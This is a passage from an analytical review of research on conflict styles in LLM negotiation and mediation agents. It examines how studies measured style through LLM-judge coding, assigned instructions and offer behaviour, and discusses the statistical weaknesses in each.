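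A speaker's role mattered more. Human sellers escalated about 16 percentage points more often than human buyers, and sellers also escalated more often in all three models, by 7 to 22 points. No trait had a detectable effect on escalation in people. The dual-concern model would predict the role difference, since the story gives buyer and seller different things to defend. The difference is also a reason not to give an AI model one label for both roles.

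### Answers that only sound like compromises

A label that correctly describes the form of an answer can still mislead about its content. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles at once, with neither taking priority. One of the eight pairs of roles was a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, sorted each answer by its form, such as taking one side, compromising, or answering from each side in turn. It also scored, from −2 to +2, how far the answer leaned towards one of the roles.

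The judge labelled 4,348 answers as compromises, and 35% of them leaned to one side. The buyer–seller pair was the most lopsided. Of its 136 compromises, 30% were in the middle, 62% leaned towards the buyer and 7% towards the seller. When a second judge, GLM-5.2, scored the answers, 54% of the ones it called compromises leaned to one side. The share depends on the judge, but both labelled many one-sided answers as compromises.

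The prices in the models' counter-offers support the idea that the buyer's and seller's roles pull answers in different directions. Models given only the buyer's role made counter-offers at 58% to 74% of the asking price. Models given only the seller's role made them at 84% to 96%, except GPT-4o mini, which never moved from the list price. The lean also depended on which role came first in the instructions, with an average score on this pair of −0.99 when the buyer's role was first and −0.17 when the seller's was.

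Lee and colleagues also varied how the instructions combined the two roles, for example by describing one person with both sets of traits or someone with two separate personas. This changed the mix of form labels almost nine times as much as ordinary paraphrasing did, but changed the average lean much less. Differences between models in their share of compromises could therefore come from differences in the prompts.

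These compromises are between two roles inside one model, so they don't measure bargaining. But the same mistake is easy to make in a negotiation. If Ana suggests a quarter past nine and calls it meeting in the middle, it sounds like a compromise, even if Ben gives up 45 minutes and she gives up only 15. A researcher who records only the label, and not the time, can't see this.

### How far to trust the coder

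Most of these results depend on an LLM judge, and researchers have checked such judges in very different ways. Friedman, Cho and colleagues (2024) give the clearest warning in *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts*. They built a tool to sort sentences into 19 negotiation codes and tested it on sentences written as ideal examples of each code. Claude 2 got 96% of them right. On four real transcripts, the tool matched human coders only about 30% of the time. A new approach based on real transcripts raised the match to between 70% and 73%.

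In the two KODIS studies, three people first tried to label 25 of the human conversations, but they agreed too little to continue. They then marked GPT-4o's labels as correct or incorrect, and agreed well. The accepted and corrected labels became the standard, and the judge was 81% accurate against it. This figure is probably too high, because a person shown a plausible label may well accept it. The check covered only conversations between people, not the models' own disputes.

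*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) shows how far apart the two kinds of check can be. An expert who reviewed a model's labels for 41 persuasion strategies confirmed 84 out of 100. But when three models labelled the same 10,600 turns separately, their agreement was only 0.38 to 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

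High agreement with a person can also mean less than it seems. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 models respond when a user pushes them, six LLM coders matched the author's independent labels with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. The human coders agreed with each other at only 0.46, which rose to 0.79 after one person ruled on their differences. The LLM coders had learned to apply one person's reading of the codebook, and other people may read it differently.

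Judges are most accurate when the categories are easy to recognise. In *ConInstruct* (2025), GPT-4o sorted models' responses to contradictory instructions into four types, including failing to mention the contradiction. Its labels matched human labels 98% of the time.

| Study | What the coder labelled | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ConInstruct* | 4 ways of handling contradictory instructions | Human labels | 98% |
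| *Conduct Under Pressure* | Replies to a pushy user | The author's labels | kappa 0.84–0.91 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 9 interests-rights-power labels | Human-corrected model labels | 81% |
| Friedman and colleagues | 19 negotiation codes, real transcripts | Human coders | about 30%, later 70–73% |
| Lee and colleagues | Form of the answer | Other LLM judges | kappa 0.62 |
| Lee and colleagues | Direction of the lean | Other LLM judges | kappa 0.84 |
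| *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* | 41 persuasion strategies | Other LLM judges | kappa 0.38–0.54 |
| *Pancasila-Dilemmas* | The five TKI styles | No comparison reported | – |

The five styles are probably among the harder categories to label, because they depend on what the speaker is trying to achieve. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, judges agreed less on the form of an answer than on its lean. Mistral Large labelled 47% of answers as presenting both sides separately, while the other four judges used that label for 18% to 24%.

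The lack of a check matters more in *Pancasila-Dilemmas* because most of the answers fell into one style. Suppose two coders each label 80% of answers as collaborating and 5% as each of the other styles. They would agree by chance on 0.8² + 4 × 0.05², or 65%, of the answers. If they agree on 81%, kappa is 0.46. If the five styles were equally common, chance agreement would be 20%, and the same 81% would give a kappa of 0.76. If 80% of answers were collaborating, a judge that gave every answer that label would be right 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

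The judge's errors distort the scores of rare styles most. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are collaborating and 5% are competing. If the judge mislabels one in twenty collaborating answers as competing and correctly labels nine in ten competing answers, the mislabelled answers make up 4% of all answers and the correctly labelled ones 4.5%. Nearly half of the answers labelled competing would then be mistakes, and a difference of a few points between two models' competing scores would mean very little.

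Human coders could check for this by oversampling the answers that the judge put in the rare categories and reporting agreement for each style separately. The large collaborating category includes both answers that only call for dialogue and answers that name a specific exchange. Coders could separate the two by checking whether an answer specifies who gives up what, and in return for what.

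## Agents instructed to negotiate in a given style

A researcher can also write a conflict style into an agent's instructions and see what changes. The same model can then handle the same dispute with and without the style, a comparison that is impossible with people because they remember their first attempt. The style might change the agent's tone, its offers or how the negotiation ends, and it might change one without the others. An agent told to compete could make threats in every message and still concede as fast as it did without that instruction.

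### Five styles in Chinese civil disputes

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* introduces AgentMediation, a system in which language-model agents play the mediator and the parties to a legal dispute. The researchers built it from 330 real civil cases in a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. The parties state their claims, the mediator suggests a solution, everyone bargains for up to five rounds, and the mediator writes a final proposal. Each party accepts it, rejects it or says it is undecided, and the mediation succeeds only if every party accepts.

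The researchers assigned one of the TKI's five styles to either one randomly chosen party or all parties. They ran the experiment on DeepSeek-V3 and repeated it on GLM-4-Plus. The table shows the share of mediations that succeeded.

| Assigned style | DeepSeek-V3, one party | DeepSeek-V3, all parties | GLM-4-Plus, one party | GLM-4-Plus, all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 71% | 71% |
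| Competing | 29% | 11% | 42% | 18% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 69% | 45% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 79% | 75% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% | 78% | 82% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% | 80% | 87% |

The large effects were all harmful. A single competing party cut DeepSeek's success rate by 53 points, whereas a single collaborating party raised it by 11. Agents with no assigned style already settled most disputes, so instructing them to be cooperative could change little. The paper describes the results for compromising as moderate, in keeping with its place in the middle of the grid, but when only one party was assigned a style, compromising had the highest success rate of the five styles on both models.

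The paper also takes the fall from 29% to 11% as a sign of group polarisation, in which people who share an attitude push each other to extremes. DeepSeek's numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the two parties decide independently. If two ordinary parties both accept 82% of the time, each accepts with probability √0.82, or about 0.91. For one ordinary and one competing party to succeed 29% of the time, the competing party must accept with probability 0.29/0.91, or 0.32. Two competing parties would then both accept 0.32² = 10% of the time, close to the observed 11%. The same calculation predicts 36% for two avoiding parties, against 37% observed. The success rate may therefore fall simply because a second party is also likely to refuse. On GLM-4-Plus, the calculation predicts 25% for competing and 67% for avoiding, against 18% and 45% observed, so those agents may have made each other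 less likely to accept, especially the avoiding ones. Some of the disputes had more than two parties, so all of these predictions are rough.

The subject of the dispute also mattered. When the researchers rewrote the facts of 100 sampled cases to stress a fight over limited resources, the success rate without any assigned style fell from 92% to 55%. In the rewritten cases, the success rate was 1% when all the parties were competing and 90% when they were all collaborating.

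### What a successful mediation leaves out

A success rate doesn't measure how much each party gained from a settlement. In the food-and-firewood task, a settlement that left an accommodating A with 6 points and B with 14 would count as a success, and so would one that left a collaborating A and B with 12 points each. The researchers didn't calculate what each settlement was worth to each party, so their data don't show the characteristic results of the five styles.

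In one study of simulated mediation, an LLM judge scored the parties' satisfaction out of 100. When every party was accommodating, the judge's rating for consensus was almost as high as when every party was collaborating (75.5 against 76.3), but satisfaction was lower (53.4 against 61.1). The paper concludes that accommodating parties agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. That is a sensible prediction from the dual-concern model, but satisfaction is the weakest measurement in the study. On 50 cases, the judge's scores agreed with the majority view of three legal experts at a kappa of only 0.36, and the experts agreed with one another at only 0.34. When experts disagree this much about how satisfied a simulated party is, a gap of about eight points is hard to interpret.

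Agreement was better for consensus (0.52) and for the risk that the dispute would end up in court (0.67), but the consensus scores vary a good deal between runs. When every DeepSeek agent was told to use the avoiding style, the average consensus score was 61 in the main experiment and 30 on the sample of 100 cases, although the success rates were 37% and 36%. The success rates are therefore safer to rely on.

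A transcript in the paper's appendix shows that negotiators can state firm limits and then make large concessions. Zhang has lost 34 sheep, which ate treated corn on Jiang's land while Jian was minding them. Zhang demands 50,000 yuan and says he can't accept less. Jian calls 10,000 his absolute limit, and Jiang says he can't go above 1,000. By the last round, Jian has agreed to pay 23,500 and Jiang 6,500, which leaves Zhang with 30,000. Someone who coded only the opening statements could label all three as competing, though each later gave up his stated limit.

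Because of this gap, it matters whether agents with an assigned style bargained in that style. Psychologists call a test of this a manipulation check. The AgentMediation researchers checked that their agents' statements resembled ones written by legal experts, and had experts compare simulated mediations of 20 disputes with versions that experts had reconstructed, but the agents in those tests had no assigned style. The paper does not establish that competing agents made smaller concessions, or that a reader could have recognised their style. The success rates show that the instruction had an effect, but an agent could have bargained as usual for five rounds and then rejected the proposal, since it decides whether to accept in a separate step at the end.

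The researchers also let agents review the conversation after each turn and either keep their style or switch. In mediations where all the parties started out avoiding, success on DeepSeek rose from 36% to 85%, but where they all started out competing, it rose only from 8% to 9%. On GLM-4-Plus, the competing agents changed most, with success rising from 18% to 44%. A style describes an agent poorly if the agent drops it as soon as it is allowed to, and which style it drops evidently depends on the model.

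### Shared styles and a mediator's score

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, also used TKI styles in simulated disputes, but did so to test mediators. They had AI agents search the web for real conflicts and rewrite them as 40 scenarios in eight areas, from healthcare to international affairs. They kept a scenario only if the parties, played by DeepSeek-V3.2, failed in all three trials to settle it without a mediator. Then they added an instruction to compete, avoid or accommodate, and measured how much eight models helped as mediators.

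Their main score, consensus gain, is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

consensus gain = 100 × (consensus with mediator − consensus without) / (1 − consensus without).

All three styles lowered the mediators' results. Competing reduced them by 19 to 64 points, and accommodating by 14 to 67. The drop with accommodating parties is more surprising, because people who put the other side's interests first should be easy to help.

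The formula may explain part of this. Suppose accommodating parties reach a consensus of 0.9 without a mediator and 0.85 with one. The score is then 100 × (−0.05)/0.1, or −50. In a more hostile dispute, where consensus without a mediator is 0.3, the same decrease of 0.05 would give a score of about −7. A mediator could therefore score badly with accommodating parties because they hardly needed one. Yun and colleagues instead read the drops as a sign that one-sided conflicts require a special ability from the mediator. Publishing the consensus that accommodating parties reached on their own would help decide between the two explanations.

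The style appears in the background that both parties and the mediator can read, so it describes the dispute as a whole rather than a private trait of one side. It can also conflict with the standard prompt, which tells each party to reach the best possible outcome for itself. An agent told to accommodate has to reconcile that goal with putting the other side first, and different models may do so differently.

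Yun and colleagues ran a manipulation check on emotion but not on conflict styles. They set the agents' emotional reactivity at different levels between 0 and 1 and asked crowdworkers which of two conversations contained the more reactive negotiator. The crowdworkers chose correctly 87% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 70% of the time with the weakest of the seven models, compared with 50% expected from guessing. An instruction about manner can thus change the tone of a conversation enough for readers to notice. For the conflict styles, the study relied on earlier work, including AgentMediation, which had no such check.

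### Hardliners who settle

An agent's prices are easier to check than its attitude. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) simulates negotiations between a freight broker and the trucking companies (carriers) it hires. The broker has a lowest and a highest rate for each load and wants to pay as little as possible. The two sides negotiate only the price and have ten rounds to agree.

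Nguyen and colleagues wrote carriers in five negotiating styles, each first as a script that computes offers by formula and then as a prompt for GPT-OSS 20B, a language model. Both versions negotiated with the same broker program. The prompts were far more specific than a TKI label. Each set an exact opening price, described how the carrier concedes, and gave a lowest acceptable rate, a maximum concession per round and the conditions for walking away. The hardliner, for example, opens 90% of the way up the broker's range, hardly moves in the early rounds, and can walk away at round 8.

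The table shows how often the two versions of each carrier reached a deal and the average agreed price, on a scale from 0 (the broker's lowest rate) to 100 (its highest).

| Carrier | Opening price in the prompt | Deals, script | Deals, language model | Agreed price, script | Agreed price, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 30 | 100% | 99.7% | 19 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 93.3% | 91.7% | 31 | 24 |
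| Deadline exploiter | 70 | 100% | 71.6% | 34 | 41 |
| Anchoring | 95 | 24.4% | 63.0% | 62 | 44 |
| Hardliner | 90 | 4.4% | 52.9% | 59 | 34 |

The language models followed the opening prices almost exactly. The hardliners opened at 90 and the anchoring carriers at 95, and the largest miss was by the tit-for-tat carriers, who opened at about 56 when the prompt said 60. Later in the negotiation the style wore off. More than half of the language-model hardliners reached a deal, at an average price of 34, so those that settled had given up most of the distance from their opening demand. They got less for their loads than the deadline exploiters did, though their prompt was supposed to make them tougher. (Only two of the 45 scripted hardliners made a deal, so their average price of 59 is very uncertain. Their low rate of agreement isn't, because it was 4.6% in a much larger set of runs.)

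The paper suggests that the models sometimes ignored their walk-away conditions, and it treats this as a benefit because the carriers became more realistic opponents with "genuine agency". For a user who has told an agent to hold out for a price, however, ignoring those conditions is a failure to follow instructions.

The deadline exploiter is meant to stall and then give way quickly in the last rounds. Every script did so in time to make a deal, but the language models missed more than a quarter of those deals, perhaps because they had trouble changing pace so sharply. Overall, the five styles differed less as prompts than as formulas. The toughest prompted agents were softer than their scripted counterparts, and the late conceders conceded too little.

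Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem for their own broker by keeping the style out of the language model altogether. Their program sets *β*, the parameter that controls how fast an agent concedes, from the room available:

*β* = 3 / (percentage gap between the target rate and the lowest rate).

The broker gives way early to secure the load when the gap is 1% (*β* = 3) and holds out when it is 7.5% (*β* = 0.4). If the broker uses a language model, the model only turns each offer into a polite message. The formula guarantees the broker's firmness, while a prompt that calls for firmness only makes it more likely.

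### A stated concern for the other side

A researcher can assign an agent a concern instead of a style. Social value orientation suits this because it measures, as a number, how heavily a person weighs someone else's payoff. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave models the orientations of real people and had them play the centipede game. Two players take turns with a pot of money that starts at 40 units and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the other player 25%. If both players pass through all six turns, they get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

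The weights from the dual-concern model predict what a player should do. Suppose a player weighs the other's money *w* times as heavily as their own, and expects the other to take at the next turn. Taking at the first turn gives the player 30 and the other 10, which the player values at 30 + 10*w*. Passing gives the player 20 and the other 60, which the player values at 20 + 60*w*. The player should therefore pass if *w* is above 0.2. The same calculation gives higher thresholds for later turns, since the amount at risk grows.

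| Turn | Payoffs if the player takes (self, other) | Payoffs if the player passes and the other then takes (self, other) | Pass if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 10 | 20, 60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60, 20 | 30, 90 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 90, 30 | 40, 120 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 120, 40 | 50, 150 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 150, 50 | 60, 180 | 0.69 |

Saponara and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3. Each prompt listed the six choices that a real participant had made in the test of social value orientation, gave the resulting score and its label, and told the model to act accordingly. The models followed the instruction, taking less often the more prosocial their profile was. The only exception was the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where models with prosocial profiles took slightly more often. On that turn, taking is the only way for either player to get any money. In most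 cases the models also became more likely to take as the game went on, as the thresholds would suggest.

With the profiles, the models also played more like the 326 people who had played the two versions. The average error in the probability of taking fell by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the one that ends with an equal split. In the first version, though, still only two models came closer to people's play than tossing a coin at every turn would have. GPT-5.4 Mini, which matched people best in the second version, passed a test on the rules of the game less than 23% of the time. It may have learned how prosocial people tend to behave without working out this game.

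The moves in the centipede game have payoffs, so the study is better evidence of a change in behaviour than a coded conversation would be. But a player only chooses between two moves, which leaves out most of what makes bargaining hard, such as finding a trade.

### Warmth and dominance in a tournament

The most extensive evidence on instructed bargaining comes from a competition run by MIT researchers and reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In the competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In two others, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, they could trade concessions across several issues.

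Entrants wrote whatever instructions they liked, so there were no assigned styles to compare. The researchers had GPT-4.5 score how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, from 0 to 100, and one of them rated a subset of the prompts as a check. Warmth here means being friendly and sociable, and showing empathy with the other side's needs. They also measured how dominant each agent was, and fitted an equation of the form

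outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × warmth + *b*₂ × dominance + error.

In the negotiations with several issues, warmer agents earned more points for themselves because they reached deals more often. They also created more joint value, and other agents rated them more favourably. These ratings correlated 0.54 with ratings by people. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

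Both results can hold because an agent's average score combines the points from its deals with its walk-away value when it reaches no deal. In the food-and-firewood task, where A's walk-away value is 4 points, a warm A might reach a deal 90% of the time and average 10 points per deal. Its overall average would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. A cold A that gets 12 points per deal but reaches one only 60% of the time would average 8.8. If the cold A reached a deal 80% of the time, it would average 10.4 and beat the warm one. The better style therefore depends on the task and on how readily opponents walk away.

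Figures for completed deals can mislead, because an agent's style affects which negotiations end in a deal. Cold agents may reach deals mainly when there is a lot to share, which would make their deals look better even if coldness didn't improve the terms. A regression on completed deals can't separate this selection effect from any effect of coldness on the terms.

No one assigned the prompts at random either. In a round-robin tournament, every agent meets the same opponents, but a person who writes a warm prompt may also know more about negotiation or write longer instructions. An apparent effect of warmth could therefore be an effect of good prompting. The winning entry combined ordinary negotiation preparation with techniques that only make sense for AI agents, which suggests that the prompts differed in much more than tone.

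The choice of model probably also made instructions matter more. Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini at a low temperature, partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than the alternatives in pilot tests. This is reasonable for a contest in prompt writing, but it means the tournament measures the effect of instructions on a model chosen partly for following them.

### Two scales in place of five boxes

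Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, who both worked on the competition, argued in 2026 that researchers should replace the five categories of conflict style with these two continuous dimensions, warmth and dominance. Categories can hide large differences between prompts and can exaggerate small ones. If the cut-off is 50 on each scale, a prompt that scores 55 on both counts as collaborating, and so does one that scores 95 on both. A prompt that scores 55 on warmth and 45 on dominance counts as accommodating, although it is nearly identical to the first. Scores also let a researcher estimate how much an outcome changes for each extra point.

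Dominance and warmth look very much like the two axes of the grid of styles, concern for self and concern for other respectively. A competing agent would be dominant and cold, and an accommodating one would be submissive and warm. But the competition defined warmth partly by an agent's manner. An agent can express real sympathy for B's cold house and still demand six of the eight packages, so separating warmth from concern for other requires scoring the offers as well as the prompt.

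The equation also leaves out the interaction between warmth and dominance, which is part of the dual-concern model. It adds the two effects, so an extra 10 points of warmth has the same predicted effect for a dominant agent as for a submissive one. Vaccaro and colleagues left out an interaction term to keep the analysis simple, and because they take negotiation theory to stress the separate contributions of the two traits. But De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon's review of studies of people suggests that a prosocial motive works together with resistance to yielding. Testing this in AI agents would require adding a term, *b*₃ × warmth × dominance, and the theory predicts that *b*₃ is positive for joint value. Without that term, two scales still describe the agents better than five categories do, but they can't show whether collaborating has an effect beyond the separate effects of warmth and dominance.

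### Real deals

In Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in 2026, AI agents negotiated on behalf of 69 of the company's employees and made 186 deals involving real goods and money rather than simulated points. Instructions to be aggressive had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on price. If half of the 186 deals had involved an aggressive agent, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a price difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. An uneven split would have made detection harder, and so would the fact that one person can account for several deals.

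If the employees chose their own agents' styles, the comparison between aggressive agents and others is observational. People who asked for a tough agent might have set higher asking prices, which would make toughness look bad for sales, or had more desirable things to sell, which would make it look good. Either could hide a real effect. Only random assignment of the instructions would rule this out.

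### How the findings fit together

Competing instructions made most of the simulated mediations fail. Tough agents got better terms in the tournament when they reached a deal, while aggression made no detectable difference in Project Deal. These findings look inconsistent because the studies measured different things under different conditions.

Style has its largest effects on whether the parties reach agreement. In AgentMediation, a mediation succeeds only if every party agrees, and the researchers measure no loss to a party that refuses, so a small increase in stubbornness can turn a success into a failure. Effects on price are smaller because the price can move only as far as the other side's limits allow. A tough agent that pushes past those limits loses the deal, and the average price excludes failed deals.

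How specific the instruction is also matters. An agent can easily obey an opening price because it can copy the number into its first message. It has to apply "hold firm" again in every round, against an opponent who keeps offering reasons to move, and the freight hardliners often gave in. A person who tells an agent to be aggressive could therefore get a more aggressive tone and a higher first demand, but much the same final price. This would be consistent with the result of Project Deal, though nobody has yet shown that it happened there.

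The last difference is the opponent. The freight carriers negotiated against a program whose offers did not depend on messages, so a carrier gained nothing by sounding tough. In the tournament, the opponents were also language models and could respond to warmth. When both sides are the same model, an instruction to one also changes the conversation the other responds to, so part of the measured effect comes from the other side's behaviour.

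### Obedience and disposition

When an agent competes after being told to, this shows that the model can act competitively, not that it is disposed to, because the same model would accommodate if instructed to. In AgentMediation, DeepSeek produced success rates from 29% to 95% depending on the style written into one party's instructions. A disposition, if the model has one, must persist when the instructions change or don't mention style.

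Saponara and colleagues found that models given someone else's social value orientation played accordingly. When the same models took the standard test of that orientation with no assigned profile, their scores had no link on average to how they played by default. The scores were also unstable. Listing the options in reverse order tended to lower them, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. The researchers concluded that assigned profiles work because models can translate a stated preference into moves, which doesn't require the models to have stable preferences.

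Researchers may learn more about models from the cases where they disobey. The freight hardliners were told to hold out but often settled anyway, possibly because training had left them inclined to agree. In AgentMediation, a single competing party lowered success by 53 points on DeepSeek and by 29 on GLM-4-Plus, from similar baselines, so GLM-4-Plus seems to have resisted that instruction more. But an agent may also disobey because it misreads a rule or loses track of it after eight rounds, and the deadline exploiters strayed in the opposite direction, agreeing less often than their instructions required. To argue that a model leans towards accommodating, a researcher would need to show that it drifts the same way under many differently worded instructions, in several tasks, and against opponents that don't reward it for giving in.

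## Styles inferred from the offers models make and accept

If a language model leans towards a particular conflict style, its offers should show this when nobody has told it how to negotiate. Three studies from 2026 count such offers. In one, models haggle over a single price; in another, they negotiate ten terms of a car sale; and in the third, they divide supplies with a teammate who threatens to leave.

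### Haggling over one price

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which a model bargains as buyer or seller against a program. The program accepts, makes a counter-offer or leaves according to formulas that depend on its hidden walk-away value, its urgency and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A language model words the program's messages, but these don't affect the program's moves. The 13 models tested were given their own walk-away value but were not assigned a style. Each took part in 1,800 negotiations, 1,200 of which had a price both sides could accept.

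The main measure is the share the model keeps of the range between the two walk-away values. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 60, a buyer who pays 46 keeps 14 of the 20 points, or 70%. The table gives results for five models and two simple formulas used for comparison.

| Agent | Deals, where one was possible | Share of the range kept in those deals | Deals the agent closed by accepting |
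|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 72% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 24% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 36% | 66% |
| Formula that concedes 30% | 99.9% | 39% | 79% |
| Formula that concedes 1% | 92% | 30% | nearly all |

The first four models had similar deal rates but bargained differently, with GLM-5.1 keeping 20 points more of the range than Doubao.

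With each offer, one formula gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its walk-away value, and the other gives up 1%. The 1% formula's offers look extremely competitive, but it kept only 30% of the range because nearly all its deals came from accepting one of the program's offers. Those deals look accommodating, although the formula has no concern for either side. A style label therefore has to take account of both what an agent proposes and what it accepts.

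Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five profiles by how their offers changed, who ended the negotiation and how much they kept. The profiles are anchor-and-hold, balanced, anchor-and-concede, accepter and refuser. Anchor-and-hold resembles competing, balanced resembles compromising, accepter resembles accommodating, and refuser resembles avoiding. No profile resembles collaborating, because the two sides negotiate only a price and have no other issue to trade against it. GPT-4o-mini fits the refuser profile, as it broke off 48% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible.

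Models in different profiles can have similar results. Gemini 3.1 Pro is classed as anchor-and-hold and Gemma 4 31B as balanced, though both kept 64% of the range in their deals. The paper's definition of the "closer rate" also needs correcting. It defines the rate as the share of negotiations that the agent ends by accepting, and gives anchor-and-hold models a rate of at least 0.75. But Claude Opus 4.7, which is in that group, accepted an offer in only 20% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, while the program accepted Claude's offer in 78%. The reported rates make sense only if they count acceptances by the other side.

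These profiles are still the best evidence so far that models have bargaining habits. No model changed profile across six versions of the program, which differed in how strongly they reacted to the model and how much their messages revealed. When the researchers tested 11 of the models with Amazon price histories instead of invented prices, the ranking by share kept was nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.90). However, all the models had the same instructions for each role, so their habits may change if the instructions are worded differently.

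Firmness on price was also separate from firmness on limits. GLM-5.1 drove the hardest bargains but went beyond its own walk-away value in 24 of the 600 negotiations where no deal was possible. Doubao, which settled quickly near the middle of the range, did so once. Both kinds of firmness fall under concern for self on the grid of styles, so a single score on that axis would hide the difference.

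All 13 models also kept less of the range, by about 1 to 7 percentage points, when the tone of the program's messages reflected its stance than when it gave little away. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages draw out extra concessions and that threatening ones make models bargain erratically. The comparison pools both kinds of message, so it can't show how much each contributes. The ten models with published figures reported the program's stance correctly only 39% to 46% of the time, while guessing among three equally common stances would be right 33% of the time.

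### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty, and randomly set how much each term mattered to each side. In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, along with advice to use it as leverage and to concede only in exchange for something. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations in each row. A score of 0 is the walk-away value and 1 is the best possible contract.

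| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer gained by more than three times the standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss was less than twice its standard error, and it was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The safe conclusion is that the seller's knowledge of the buyer's priorities helped the buyer and did not help the seller.

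The sellers had noticed the information. The researchers used a language model to extract, from each agent's written reasoning, what the agent believed the other side wanted. Informed agents soon identified most of the other side's five main priorities correctly. One informed buyer correctly listed the seller's top three (a higher price, a sedan and annual service) before either side had made an offer.

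Cosentino and colleagues then measured how agents used this knowledge. For each new offer, they added up the changes in the direction that the agent believed the other side preferred. They also averaged the changes on the agent's own most important terms and called this average its own gain. They argue that an agent that trades well should have a positive own gain when it concedes. When agents conceded, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative.

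That measure is too strict, as the food-and-firewood task shows. Suppose A first demands 14 points to 6, keeping all the food and half the firewood, and then moves to the 12-to-12 deal by giving up the firewood. A collaborator should make this move, but A gains nothing on food and loses on firewood. Under this measure, an agent that opens high and then log-rolls would look like one that simply gives things away.

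The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price for it, since the average price differed by less than $1,000 from deals in which the buyer gave way. These sellers conceded without a return, which is the sign of accommodating.

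In 123 deals for sedans, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price. An agent that happened to open high could therefore get the price expected of a competitive negotiator without caring much about money. Researchers who infer agents' styles from their deals should record who made the first offer and at what price, and vary both.

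The agents' messages and deals differed most clearly when the researchers required both agents to write a plan before every offer, naming a concession, a request in return, and a package combining the two. A coder would probably label most of the resulting messages as collaborating. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered the accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each message proposes a sensible exchange, but the seller's exchange cancels the one the buyer proposed.

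The plans did not improve the deals. The researchers measured how far each deal was from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the average distance was 0.053 without the plans and 0.058 with them. The failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, but this could be chance, because two runs of the same setup, with no lists or plans, had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

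The lists of priorities brought deals closer to efficiency, reducing the distance from 0.084 to 0.053, and raised the sum of the two scores by about 5%. So the agents made some use of what they knew, mostly by giving the buyer more of what the buyer wanted.

This was partly due to the instructions, which told every agent that making a deal was important and that it should move towards the other side's terms in later rounds. They also set each walk-away value at the worst contract the rules allowed, so almost any deal was better than none. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may trade better.

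### A teammate who threatens to leave

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested newer models under pressure. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks on eight aspects of teamwork, 30 of them about handling conflict. In most of these, the model divides resources with a teammate who values them differently, and is told to aim for the highest combined total. Many of the tasks come from recorded negotiations between people. In one, two groups of campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each group values one item at 5 points per package, one at 4 and one at 3, and if they can't agree, each group gets 5 points.

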